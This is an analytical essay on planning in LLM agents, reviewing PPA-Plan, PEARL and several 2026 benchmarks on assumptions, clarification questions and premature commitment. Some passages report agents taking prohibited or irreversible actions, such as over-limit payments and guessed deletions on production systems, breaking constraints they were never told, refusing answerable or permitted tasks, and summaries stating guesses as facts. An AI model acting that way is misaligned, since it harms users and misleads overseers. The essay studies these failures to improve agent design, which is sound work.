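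Adding such a line to a PEARL-style executor would be easy, but models can also give up too readily. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on questions about research papers and let them answer that a question was unanswerable. The models refused 24% to 40% of the answerable questions when they had only a few retrieved passages to read, and 13% to 18% when the full papers were in the prompt.

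### What the planner can see

Kim and colleagues attribute failures like these to planners that rely on "surface-level textual patterns present in long-context inputs". That can't be quite right for PEARL, because its planner never receives the long input. The same is true of PPA-Plan, the system they propose instead. They write its planning step as

P⁽⁰⁾ = M_plan(q, A, C_neg),

where P⁽⁰⁾ is the first version of the plan, M_plan is the planner, q is the question, A is the list of actions and C_neg is a set of warnings about likely mistakes. The document, D, appears only when the executor carries out the plan.

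This planner hasn't read the document, so any surface cue that misleads it must come from the question, the action list or the examples in the prompt. Patterns in the document can still mislead the executor. The two failures are better evidence of a different problem, that the planner has to make assumptions about the text, such as that every rescue is called a rescue or that the author explains the murder.

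Kim and colleagues defend planning without the document as efficient. They argue that it is enough to design the whole plan before execution because all the evidence is already in the provided text. But only the executor has access to that text, so the planner cannot detect chapter headings, an unreliable narrator or two characters with the same name, and a good plan might depend on any of these.

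Showing the planner the document does not necessarily help. Plan-and-Solve, one of the methods in the same study, puts the document and the question into a single prompt and asks the model to make a plan and carry it out. It was slightly less accurate than answering directly with all three models tested. This isn't a clean test, because the plan, the working and the answer all had to fit into 512 output tokens.

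### How PPA-Plan adds warnings

PPA-Plan keeps PEARL's action list and execution method but changes what happens before execution. The change is meant to prevent mistakes rather than repair them, because models tend not to revise a plan once they have written it.

The pitfall predictor is a separate call to the language model that receives only the question. It is prompted to act as an exam designer and list up to three ways a keyword search or superficial reading would give a wrong answer, without suggesting a solution.

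Before writing the plan, the planner receives these warnings and must write a short paragraph on how to avoid each mistake. Kim and colleagues call this paragraph strategy reasoning. They added it because a model that receives only prohibitions often ignores them or doesn't know what to do instead.

If the parser rejects the plan, the corrector receives the question, the warnings, the latest faulty version and the error message. It tries up to seven times to fix the format, with instructions to keep the original logic.

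Suppose the question is again "How many times did Mara save her brother?" The predictor might warn against three assumptions:

- that the story describes every rescue with the word "save"
- that Mara is the rescuer in every passage about a rescue
- that the story states the total somewhere

The planner could respond by searching for events instead of words, checking who did what, and counting only at the end:

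```
1. dangers = FIND_ALL_ISSUES(CTX, "one person gets another out of danger")
2. rescues = KEEP_IF(CTX, dangers, "Mara acts and her brother is in danger")
3. total = COUNT_X(CTX, rescues)
```

The planner has to define any action that isn't on the list. If it leaves KEEP_IF undefined, the parser reports an unknown action and the corrector adds the definition. Step 1 should then return four events: the river, the guard, the fire and the dog. Step 2 should drop the dog, because in that event the brother saves Mara. Step 3 should count three, which is correct.

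The warnings have dealt with both false assumptions in the original plan. But the parser would have accepted that plan too, since a plan can be correctly formatted and still have faulty logic. The new plan works only if the executor recognises the scene with the guard as a rescue, although nobody in it is drowning or burning. The example also slightly favours PPA-Plan, because the method's prompts already include a worked example of the same type, "How many times has Critten been a Nilly?", with a warning that the text may not state the total and a plan that finds the events before counting them.

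### Accuracy on four datasets

Kim and colleagues tested PPA-Plan with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B on four sets of questions:

- QuALITY, using 1,000 questions divided between long and short contexts as in the PEARL study.
- ConditionalQA, using 1,000 yes-or-no questions from a collection in which an answer may hold only under certain conditions.
- LongReason, which consists of synthetic reasoning problems with added context. Half of the 1,000 questions came with 16,000 tokens of text and half with 32,000.
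- Qasper, using 900 questions about research papers that call for free answers.

The overall accuracy below is the average for the first three. The researchers did not calculate accuracy for Qasper, because its answers are not multiple-choice.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 71.4% | 68.5% | 71.3% |
| Chain of thought | 74.5% | 68.7% | 72.8% |
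| Plan-and-Solve | 71.2% | 65.3% | 70.7% |
| ReAct | 60.5% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| PEARL | 70.8% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| PPA-Plan | 74.1% | 72.6% | 77.1% |

PEARL beats direct answering by about four points with GPT-4, but it has no advantage with Llama, Qwen or GPT-4o-mini. PPA-Plan beats PEARL with all three of these models. It also beats chain of thought by about four points with Llama and Qwen, but chain of thought is much simpler and does marginally better with GPT-4o-mini.

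Most of PPA-Plan's improvement over PEARL comes from LongReason, where it gains 11 to 12 points. It gains two or three points on QuALITY, and on ConditionalQA it does worse than PEARL with two of the three models. On LongReason, PEARL scored below direct answers with every model. Its actions may be part of the reason, since GPT-4 derived them from QuALITY questions, many of them about stories, and actions such as FIND_CHARACTER and FIND_EMOTION are not much use for a reasoning problem. PPA-Plan starts from the same list, although both systems let the planner invent new actions.

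The study also uses another model to score whether the written answer is likely to imply the reference answer. With Llama, PPA-Plan scores 70.0 on this measure, PEARL 68.9 and chain of thought 30.6. Kim and colleagues take PPA-Plan's lead over chain of thought as evidence of better reasoning. But PEARL, whose plans they criticise, scores almost as high, so most of the lead seems to come from something PPA-Plan and PEARL share, such as the form of their answers.

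### Which questions count

The main comparison includes only questions on which every method produced an output. This matters because many plans never ran. These are the percentages of questions for which execution failed:

| Dataset | GPT-4o-mini: PEARL | PPA-Plan | Llama-3.1-8B: PEARL | PPA-Plan | Qwen-2.5-14B: PEARL | PPA-Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 27.4% | 3.1% | 39.4% | 19.7% | 17.4% | 13.3% |
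| ConditionalQA | 9.4% | 0.4% | 60.0% | 22.8% | 20.7% | 5.0% |
| LongReason | 34.3% | 6.7% | 62.0% | 35.1% | 30.7% | 14.0% |
| Qasper | 45.9% | 1.0% | 65.6% | 23.2% | 38.2% | 11.2% |

With Llama, PEARL failed on 62% of the LongReason questions, so the comparison can cover at most 380 of the 1,000. The remaining questions may well be easier than those it failed on.

The restriction hides much of PPA-Plan's advantage over PEARL, because it removes the questions on which PEARL produced nothing. But it also removes the questions on which PPA-Plan failed, which makes planning look better compared with answering directly, since a direct answer has no plan format to get wrong. On the full LongReason set, PPA-Plan's accuracy with Qwen is 59.8%, compared with 72.3% on the restricted set. Kim and colleagues don't give full-set figures for direct answers or chain of thought, so either might beat PPA-Plan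 there.

The failures may also be due to weak models. In the original study, GPT-4 wrote the plans and failed to produce a valid one for only 4 of 1,000 questions, which PEARL answered directly. An agent built on a current model would probably have few such failures and could handle them the same way.

### Better plans or better formatting?

Kim and colleagues removed parts of PPA-Plan and measured accuracy on the full LongReason set. The table below shows those results and the share of plans with a valid format.

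| Parts in use | GPT-4o-mini: correct | Valid format | Qwen-2.5-14B: correct | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 37.7% | – | 40.9% | – |
| + warnings | 53.1% | 79.7% | 48.5% | 67.4% |
| + warnings and strategy reasoning | 47.5% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 72.9% |
| + warnings, strategy reasoning and corrector | 60.9% | 93.3% | 59.8% | 86.0% |

The warnings alone add 15 points for GPT-4o-mini and 8 for Qwen. Strategy reasoning leads GPT-4o-mini to produce more complicated plans, which lowers its accuracy unless the corrector repairs them.

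Dividing accuracy by the share of valid plans gives an estimate of how accurate the plans are when they run. The three results are 67%, 64% and 65% for GPT-4o-mini, and 72%, 69% and 70% for Qwen. By this measure, strategy reasoning and the corrector raised accuracy because more plans ran, not because the plans that ran were better. The estimate is rough because each version of the system produced valid plans for a different set of questions.

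The warnings seem to improve the plans themselves. PPA-Plan still leads PEARL by 11 to 12 points on the restricted LongReason set, where both methods produced an answer to every question. Formatting failures can't explain that lead because the comparison excludes them, and strategy reasoning doesn't seem to explain it either.

Plans also change when Qwen receives warnings and writes out a strategy. On LongReason, they grow from an average of 4.5 steps to 5.7, and actions such as INFER and SUMMARIZE_X become more common, while FIND_CHARACTER and IDENTIFY_ELEMENT become rarer. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a shift from keyword search to logical analysis. The names of actions are weak evidence for that, because the same model carries out every action by reading the same document, and a step called INFER can still rely on matching a keyword.

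Longer plans also use more tokens. Kim and colleagues report that on the 16,000-token LongReason questions, PPA-Plan used an average of 7,275 tokens and PEARL used 8,207. Both figures are smaller than the document itself, so they must exclude execution, during which the model rereads the document for every step.

### How good the warnings are

The predictor works from the question alone, so it has to guess what the document is like, just as the planner does. Kim and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge about 300 warnings that Qwen wrote for 100 LongReason questions. It labelled 31.9% ungrounded, meaning that nothing in the text suggested the risk, and 21.9% harmful, meaning that they pointed away from the correct reasoning. The two groups overlap, and the reported accuracy figures are possible only if nearly every harmful warning was also ungrounded.

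In the Mara example, a warning not to count rescues that Mara only dreamed about would be ungrounded if the story has no dreams. The planner would do some extra work, but the answer would still be three. A warning to count only physical rescues would be harmful, because the plan would then exclude the scene with the guard and the answer would be two.

Answers were correct 71.2% of the time when the warning was valid and 64.6% when it wasn't. Kim and colleagues conclude that the system is robust to bad warnings, but the sample is too small to tell. Even if we treat each warning as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from accuracy about 5 points higher with bad warnings to about 18 points lower. The comparison also doesn't show how often the same questions would have been answered correctly without a warning.

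A developer could try to filter the warnings by checking them against the document before planning. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a step to verify them but have not tested one.

### Models as judges

Both studies measure accuracy by using a model to match free answers to multiple-choice options. In the PEARL study, three people also matched 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4 about 83% of the time. Error of this size can easily hide a difference of a few points between two methods, or create one if the model is biased toward longer answers.

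Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, then tried alternatives on 200 LongReason answers from Qwen. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, PPA-Plan scored 60.5% and PEARL 54.5%. With GPT-4o and a different prompt, both scored 69%. GPT-4o tended to pick an option even when none really fitted, so a vague answer could be marked correct, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to choose. PPA-Plan's lead over PEARL is largest on LongReason, but even there it depends partly on how the judge is instructed.

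The bigger limitation is the age and size of the models that generated the plans. All three date from 2024, two are small enough to run on a single graphics card, and none is a reasoning model. A reasoning model may identify the pitfalls without a separate call. It is not yet known whether explicit warnings would still help such a model, but this would be easy to test.

### Finding what a text implies

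A plan that specifies events instead of keywords works only if the executor can find those events. In the Mara story, the executor must recognise a rescue in a passage that never uses the word "rescue".

In the usual test of whether a model can find something in a long text, called a needle in a haystack, the tester hides a sentence in thousands of words of unrelated text and asks a question about it. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, point out that the question and the hidden sentence often share words, so a model can succeed by literal matching. Their benchmark, NoLiMa, avoids this overlap. For example, the tester hides a sentence mentioning that Stuart has been vegan for years, then asks which character cannot eat brandade. To answer, the model has to know that brandade contains fish.

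Small models find this very hard. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller relative of the Qwen model in the PPA-Plan study.

In this 2026 study, the model's accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% with 4,000 tokens of text to 17.2% with 32,000. On a more conventional question-answering task, it fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. The gap between the tasks is very large, though word overlap is not the only difference between them.

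Banerjee and colleagues tested newer models on an adapted version of NoLiMa. Some questions need one piece of background knowledge, such as that vegans don't eat fish, and others need two, as in the brandade question. The hidden sentence never states the answer in the question's own words. Each model answered 16 questions of each type at every length, and the table shows how many it got right when it only had to give an answer.

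| Model | 100,000 characters: one inference | Two inferences | Longest text tested: one inference | Two inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 (1 million) | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 13 | 16 (1 million) | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 13 | 9 (700,000) | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 14 | 8 | 8 (1 million) | 4 |

The same study includes a test in which the question shares many words with the facts needed to answer it. The model has to combine two hidden facts, for instance that a company launched a smart wearable called FitBand and that the company is based in Mumbai. The question asks which smart wearable was launched by a company based in Mumbai. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash got at least 98% of these right at every length up to a million characters, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 93% to 100% up to 700,000. So Sonnet could handle a text of that length when the wording matched, but found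 only about half of the implied answers. This test also hid the facts among unrelated single facts instead of passages from books, which probably made the matching facts stand out more.

GPT-5's near-perfect results show that not all language models have this weakness. But with 16 questions per cell, the test could have missed occasional errors, and the NoLiMa results don't include the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

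Passages that resemble the correct one also make questions harder to answer. *UNREAL* (2026) tested this on NoLiMa, always with the correct passage present. Filler that a search had selected as relevant to the question lowered scores more than the same amount of random filler. In the Mara story, the scene with the dog is this kind of passage because it includes a rescue and both siblings.

Some agents search for relevant passages first and give the executor only those. This works much better for questions that need one fact than for questions that need several. Banerjee and colleagues tested a search that matches passages by meaning on 2,255 questions about news articles that each required two to four facts. The ten best passages contained at least one of the required facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. Counting requires finding every instance, so a plan that begins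 with such a search can easily undercount, even if it doesn't rely on keywords.

Asking the executor to cite the lines it used makes some of these omissions visible. On 50 of the news questions, with all the relevant articles in the prompt, GPT-5 answered 86% correctly, but only 28% of its responses were correct and cited every required fact. For the Mara question, a reader could see from a list of cited scenes that the guard was missing, but not from the answer "two" alone.

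## Finding what a plan takes for granted

Before a plan runs, a reader can find many of the gaps that a list of cited scenes would later expose in the answer. To do this, the reader asks what each step needs and how the planner could know it.

### Auditing a plan step by step

1. For each step, write down its preconditions and its arguments, which are the values it uses, such as a file name, a date or a label like #E1.
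2. Mark each item as stated (the user or the task's rules gave it), observed (a tool returned it during this run), inferred (it follows from stated or observed items) or assumed (none of these).
3. Add two items that belong to no single step: that the goal can be reached, and that it is what the user wants.
4. For each assumption, count the later steps that need it and note the cheapest way to check it.
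5. Start with assumptions that many steps need and that are cheap to check. If a step is irreversible, such as a payment or a deletion, put the assumptions behind it at the top regardless.

The Mara plan searches a story for the word "save", lists the passages it finds, counts them and answers with the count. Its audit looks like this:

| What must be true | Step | Status | Later steps that need it | Cheapest check |
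|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara has one brother | 1 | Stated in the question | 3 | None needed |
| Every rescue scene contains "save" | 1 | Assumed | 3 | Read the whole story for rescues |
| Mara is the rescuer in every passage found | 2 | Assumed | 2 | Read the passages found |
| Each passage describes exactly one rescue | 2 | Assumed | 2 | Read the passages found |
| #E2 is a list that can be counted | 3 | Inferred from step 2 | 1 | None needed |
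| The story settles the number | Goal | Assumed | All | Read the whole story |
| "Save" covers any kind of rescue | Goal | Assumed | All | Ask, or name the scenes in the answer |

Nothing in the table has the status "observed", because the planner hasn't opened the story.

Reading the two passages is the easiest check, and it would remove the dog scene, in which the brother does the rescuing. But the count would then fall from two to one, further from the correct answer of three, because the errors from the two false assumptions had partly cancelled out. Here it is better to start with the assumption that the most steps depend on, the one about wording, than with the one that is easiest to check.

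Whether an assumption is a safe guess also matters. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, rank the details of a request by

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability),

with each factor set to 0, 0.5 or 1. A detail that the task can't do without and that nobody could guess scores 1. An equally vital detail that the agent could probably work out scores 0.5. The number of dependent steps is a rough substitute for criticality.

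Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose that an agent may act on a claim only when its observations show that the claim holds, when the user has settled the matter after being asked, or when the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. For the Mara question, an answer that names the three scenes meets the last condition, since a user who doesn't count the guard can subtract one.

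### Whether asking for assumptions helps

In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman describe a model that had to compute monthly returns for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The membership file stored each date's companies in one long string, but the model assumed one column per company. Its attempts to read the file failed, and the run ended without output. If it had read only the first company in each string without raising an error, it would have produced a normal-looking table that tracked a single stock.

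Their benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, measures whether a model mentions such hazards and whether its data is correct. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 39 task settings, three times each, first in an ordinary agent loop and then in one that began with a separate planning call and ended with a check. The planning call set out the goals, the likely input files and the topics the answer should cover. With the planning call and check, the share of hazards the model reported rose from 0.74 to 0.90, and its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.90.

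Better first attempts after planning account for 57% of the rise in score. Another 48% came from accepting answers with a harmless formatting error, and 6% from retrying after the check. Lower scores on some tasks offset 10%. The saved outputs don't allow the same breakdown for the hazards, so accepting formatting errors may explain part of that rise too. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gained nothing.

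In the ordinary loop, Haiku overlooked only 1 of 19 problems with units but all 18 cases where a file didn't match its documented format. A model asked only to list its assumptions may therefore leave out the kinds it tends to overlook, so a developer who knows of one should ask about it specifically.

### Assumptions about the current state

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents check the state before they act. They described 50 tasks in plain English and judged every action against a PDDL model that the agents never saw. The tasks cover five domains, including Blocksworld, Logistics and a new one about assigning patients to hospital beds. Ten of the tasks have no solution.

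Offline planners read the task description and returned a complete plan. Online agents made one call at a time, either to inspect the task, the rules or the current state, or to act. An agent's first impossible action ended its run.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. All four are old by late 2026, and two are cheaper, lower-tier versions. The researchers deliberately excluded reasoning models because the prompting methods they tested were designed for models without that training. The study comprises 1,800 runs across six prompting strategies offline and three agent architectures online. The table gives each model's best result on the 40 solvable tasks.

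| Model | Best offline | Best online |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% |

The online agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. Impossible actions ended about two thirds of their runs on solvable tasks.

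This gap is surprising, because acting online is never harder than planning offline if the agent may make enough calls. The proof constructs an online agent from any offline planner:

1. The agent makes c looking calls that together reveal everything in the offline task description. Here c is 4: the overview, the objects, the possible actions and the current state.
2. It runs the offline planner on that information and obtains a plan π with |π| actions.
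3. It carries out those actions in order and then submits, or declares the task unsolvable if the planner did.

This takes at most c + |π| + 1 calls. The simulator starts in the same state and follows the same rules as the offline check, so a plan that is valid offline also succeeds online. If the offline plan is wrong, it scores zero, so the agent can't do worse. The limit was 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever was larger. A task whose shortest plan has ten actions allowed 30 calls, and this agent would need 15. Every successful offline plan in the study fitted within its limit.

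The environment therefore didn't cause the gap. But the proof depends on the opening calls revealing everything, which isn't guaranteed for a web agent that can't see the next page. The proof also doesn't identify the cause. Looking too little can't fully explain the gap, because the offline planners never looked at all and did better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. The rule that one impossible action ends the run also hurt the online agents, whereas many real tools would return an error and let them continue.

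Newer models do check for missing information when something prompts them to. In one task set by Zhao and colleagues, the agent must cancel a passenger's flight booking knowing only her name. Its search shows one booking but reports two matches. Across 16 tasks of this kind, 23 of 36 earlier models acted on the visible record in more than half of their runs. When the search listed both records, only 6 did. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra opened the second record every time and never acted on the first.

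But when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, those three models acted in 93% to 100% of runs. To catch this assumption, an auditor has to check whether the tool returns every match, because the plan alone doesn't show that.

A tool can also leave out the fact that decides whether an action is allowed. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of tasks that differ only in such facts. In one pair, the user requests a payment of $42,800, and the approver's limit is either $30,000 or $50,000. GPT-6 Luna took a prohibited action in 3.0% of the tasks when all the facts were visible, and at least once in 21.0% when deciding facts were hidden. The second figure is higher partly because each task was tested with several different omissions. On average, 7.9% of those tests ended in a prohibited action.

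The researchers then added an audit tool that returned the missing facts on request. GPT-6 Luna's rate of prohibited actions fell back to 3.0%, but the model was also overcautious, completing only 51.0% of the permitted tasks even with all the facts visible. Qwen3-14B often acted without consulting the tool and still took a prohibited action in 94.0% of the tasks.

### Assumptions about what the user meant

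A request may leave out the result the user wants, the information needed to produce it, or the limits on what the agent may do. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of these gaps in *AM-BENCH*. For each of 48 computer tasks, they wrote a complete request and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing.

The tests covered two DeepSeek V4 models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses, which are the programs that manage a model's context and tool calls. Every combination was run three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table gives the percentage of runs that finished the task, obeyed the constraints, and did both.

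| Request | Finished | Obeyed constraints | Both | Both, if questions were answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
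| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

When the instructions lack a clear goal or context, most runs never finish, which at least alerts the user. When they lack the constraints, agents finish as often as they do with full instructions but break rules they didn't know about. These violations are partly a result of the design, because the tasks offered tools that broke the hidden rules and an agent can't knowingly obey a rule that nobody has mentioned. Still, a user who sees only the finished work would not notice them, so an audit should always cover what the agent must not touch.

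Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. For the last column, Huang and colleagues took every run in which the agent had asked something and substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete request. This generously assumes that one question recovers all the missing information. The estimated gain is large when the goal is missing but only about three points when constraints are missing, because agents seldom asked about them. The harness strongly affected how often agents asked questions, with 26.6% of runs on incomplete requests including one in NullClaw and 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

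Agents also guess when a request doesn't identify its target. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance work, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, and varied the wording. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini or DeepSeek V4. When the instruction named one exact target, agents did what the user intended and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. That fell to 8.6% when the instruction used the vaguest references, which fitted several objects.

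Agents acted 64.0% of the time when the instruction placed the work on a shared production system, where a mistake is irreversible, and 65.5% of the time when it placed the work in a contained environment. An auditor therefore can't count on agents to be more careful with irreversible steps.

### When to ask and when to guess

Planners often do better when they can ask the user about missing details. Pu and colleagues removed one or two details from each of 100 tool-use tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve. The model then solved 47% of them without asking questions and 78% when it could question a simulated user. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 percentage points from being able to ask, though GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Sonnet 4.5 in only 73%.

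Planning first may lead a model to ask more questions. Pu and colleagues compared four ways of prompting GPT-5.2 on a set of office tasks, and the model asked the most questions with the plan-and-execute prompt. They suggest that writing a plan makes gaps easier to see.

But a planner can sometimes fill in a missing detail without asking. In a small group of the tool-use tasks, the missing detail was background knowledge, such as the meaning of a jargon term. Opus 4.5 solved 91.7% of these tasks without asking, and it did no better when it could ask.

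Asking the user a question can turn a success into a failure. In a case from *PersonaCUABench* (2026), an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users replied 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. The same request succeeded when the agent asked nothing. Agents in this benchmark asked 609 questions, of which 24% concerned something the user had left out and 53% something the request already stated. The simulated users added details absent from the task in 78% of their answers, so real users might cause fewer failures. Even so, the agent that asked about the year could have checked which years the website covered.

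Asking more questions improves results only up to a point. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), success was highest with a moderate number of questions, then levelled off or declined. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone and can consult the user's history. By default, even the best agent asked for only 44.3% of the information only the user could supply. Adding a separate phase for questions raised both that share and the success rate, but more of the questions were unnecessary.

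An agent may be unsure for reasons the user can't help with. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the model separately rate its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request at every step. The agent asks the user a question only when its uncertainty about the request passes a threshold. An agent choosing among many similar shirts may have low confidence in its choice, but it needs to ask only if the user didn't specify a size or colour. On household tasks, half of them underspecified, this method improved the F1 score, which penalises both missed and needless questions, by 73% over a single confidence number, averaged over five models including GPT-5.1.

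Asking the user makes sense when only the user knows the answer and a wrong guess would cause serious problems. If the planner can find the answer with a tool, it should do that instead. If it can do neither, it can state how likely the assumption is to be true and prepare for the case where it is false. A planner can also work on other tasks while it waits for a reply. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that do this, and the audit's count of dependent steps shows which parts of a plan can go ahead.

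### The assumption that the goal can be reached

Every plan rests on the unstated assumption that the task can be solved. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made ten unsolvable tasks by slightly changing solvable ones, for example by removing the only truck in the destination city. The systems recognised that a task was unsolvable in 32 of 360 runs (8.9%). Thirteen of the 22 correct offline verdicts were on a single task, in which a robot's grippers could never pick up a ball. Acting didn't reveal the problem either, and about nine in ten of the online runs that missed it ended with an impossible action.

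The systems rarely made the opposite mistake, declaring a goal unreachable only once in 1,440 runs on solvable tasks. When one of these models says a task can't be done, the claim deserves attention, but the absence of such a claim is little evidence that the task is possible. In 2024, the reasoning model o1-preview did somewhat better on impossible Blocksworld tasks but still failed to identify most of them, so reasoning may help without solving the problem.

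An auditor can often find an obstacle by working backwards from the goal. If a package has to reach an address in another city, some truck must make the final delivery, so there must be a truck in that city or a way to bring one there. This check can reveal a missing truck before any package moves. It can't show that a goal is reachable, because a plan may be able to meet each requirement separately but not all of them together.

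### Guesses that the notes record as fact

An agent that works for a long time eventually fills its context. Many systems then have a model replace the history with a short summary, a process called compaction. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as summarisers, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. Partway through each task, the summariser cut the history to about a tenth of its length, and the same agent continued. The agent then solved 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser.

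In one task, the agent had to identify a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s. The new school had a Latin name and was in a town whose history went back to the second half of the 19th century. The question didn't mention gold, but in its second round of searching the agent added "gold rush town" to a query, and it repeated the idea in six of the next seven rounds. The gold rush then appeared in all twelve summaries as part of the question.

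The history also contained a weak candidate, Emmanuel College in Warrnambool, Australia, whose name is Hebrew. Two of the summaries that presented it as the answer led the agent to submit the wrong school after two actions. Other summaries included the true but irrelevant point that Warrnambool wasn't really a gold-rush town. In most of these runs, the agent turned to Columba Catholic College, which is in a gold-rush town but was formed from three schools, not two.

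About one run in six found the correct school, a convent school that became part of Veritas College in a South African mining town. One successful run also looked for gold-rush towns before considering other mining towns, so the false clue made success harder but not impossible. Another succeeded because of a web page that reproduced the benchmark's question.

This is a single case, but Chen and colleagues found the same type of error in many failed runs. The summary presented something tentative as settled in 56.7% of the failed runs that stopped early and 46.0% of those that ran out of actions.

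An agent could guard against this by copying the audit's labels into its notes. Its notes on the school would then include "stated: history from the later 19th century" and "assumed: gold-rush town, added in the second search". Without the label, the agent may treat the guess as a clue from the user in every later step that uses the notes.

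## Deciding how much to plan before looking

For each fact that an audit marks as assumed, the planner can either guess and keep planning, or plan only the steps that the known facts support, carry them out, and look at the result before deciding the rest. Premature commitment means fixing later steps before the information that should decide them is available. Looking first avoids it, but usually takes another call to the model.

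### The price of a guess

Suppose an agent has to reach a named room in a building without knowing which rooms connect. It guesses every link of the route, and each guess is right with probability 0.83, independently of the others. A three-link plan is entirely correct with probability 0.83³ ≈ 57%, and a six-link plan with probability 0.83⁶ ≈ 33%. The next section extends this calculation to long chains.

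Those odds look poor, but a plan that breaks halfway still gets the agent part of the way. Assume that a wrong guess costs one failed action and one call to replan, and that the failure reveals the correct link. Over n links, each guessed right with probability p, the committing planner expects n(1 − p) failures, so it makes 1 + n(1 − p) calls. A cautious planner that looks after every link makes n calls and has no failures. If a call costs c and a failed action costs f, committing is cheaper when

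f / c < (np − 1) / (n(1 − p)).

With p = 0.83, the right-hand side is 2.9 for three links and 3.9 for six. The six-link plan is much more likely to break, but committing to it makes more sense because it takes about two calls, while the cautious planner takes six. Committing saves no calls when np is 1 or less, for example when the agent guesses three links and each guess has a one-in-three chance of being right.

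The assumptions favour committing to a guess over looking first. Finding a door locked rules out that door but doesn't reveal which one is right. The penalty for a failed action, f, can also be very large, as when a payment goes to the wrong account.

### Two worlds with missing facts

Huang and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, using two simulated worlds with 100 problems each. In Coin Collector, the agent knows which of nine rooms it is in and which one holds a coin, but not how the rooms connect. In a simplified version of ALFWorld, a household simulation, the agent has to move an object to a container in another room, such as slippers to the hall cabinet. It doesn't know how the five rooms connect or where anything is.

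The researchers compared planners, which write the actions themselves, with PDDL writers, which describe the world in PDDL and leave the plan to a classical planner. Each came in two versions. The cautious version uses only stated or observed facts and heads for a subgoal, such as an unexplored room, when it can't yet plan as far as the goal. The committing version fills in every missing fact, plans to the goal, and replans only when the simulator rejects an action.

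The cautious planner follows ReAct, and the one that commits to a plan follows Plan-and-Act. However, one version of Plan-and-Act commits to less because it replans after every step.

In Coin Collector, the committing methods ran with and without a list of ten statistics about the floor plans. One statistic was that room 3 lies directly west of room 8 in 83% of cases. ALFWorld came with no statistics, but its rooms had realistic contents, so a model could use common sense. The table shows the average number of failed attempts and model calls per Coin Collector problem, in that order.

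| Method | DeepSeek-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious planner | 0.03 / 4.23 | 0.09 / 4.43 | 0.00 / 4.45 |
| Committing planner, no statistics | 3.10 / 4.09 | 2.69 / 3.68 | 2.61 / 3.61 |
| Committing planner, statistics | 1.47 / 2.47 | 1.51 / 2.51 | 1.62 / 2.62 |
| Cautious PDDL writer | 1.59 / 5.84 | 0.29 / 4.91 | 0.32 / 4.68 |
| Committing PDDL writer, no statistics | 3.11 / 4.20 | 2.89 / 3.90 | 2.88 / 4.46 |
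| Committing PDDL writer, statistics | 2.03 / 3.10 | 2.11 / 3.11 | 2.10 / 3.59 |

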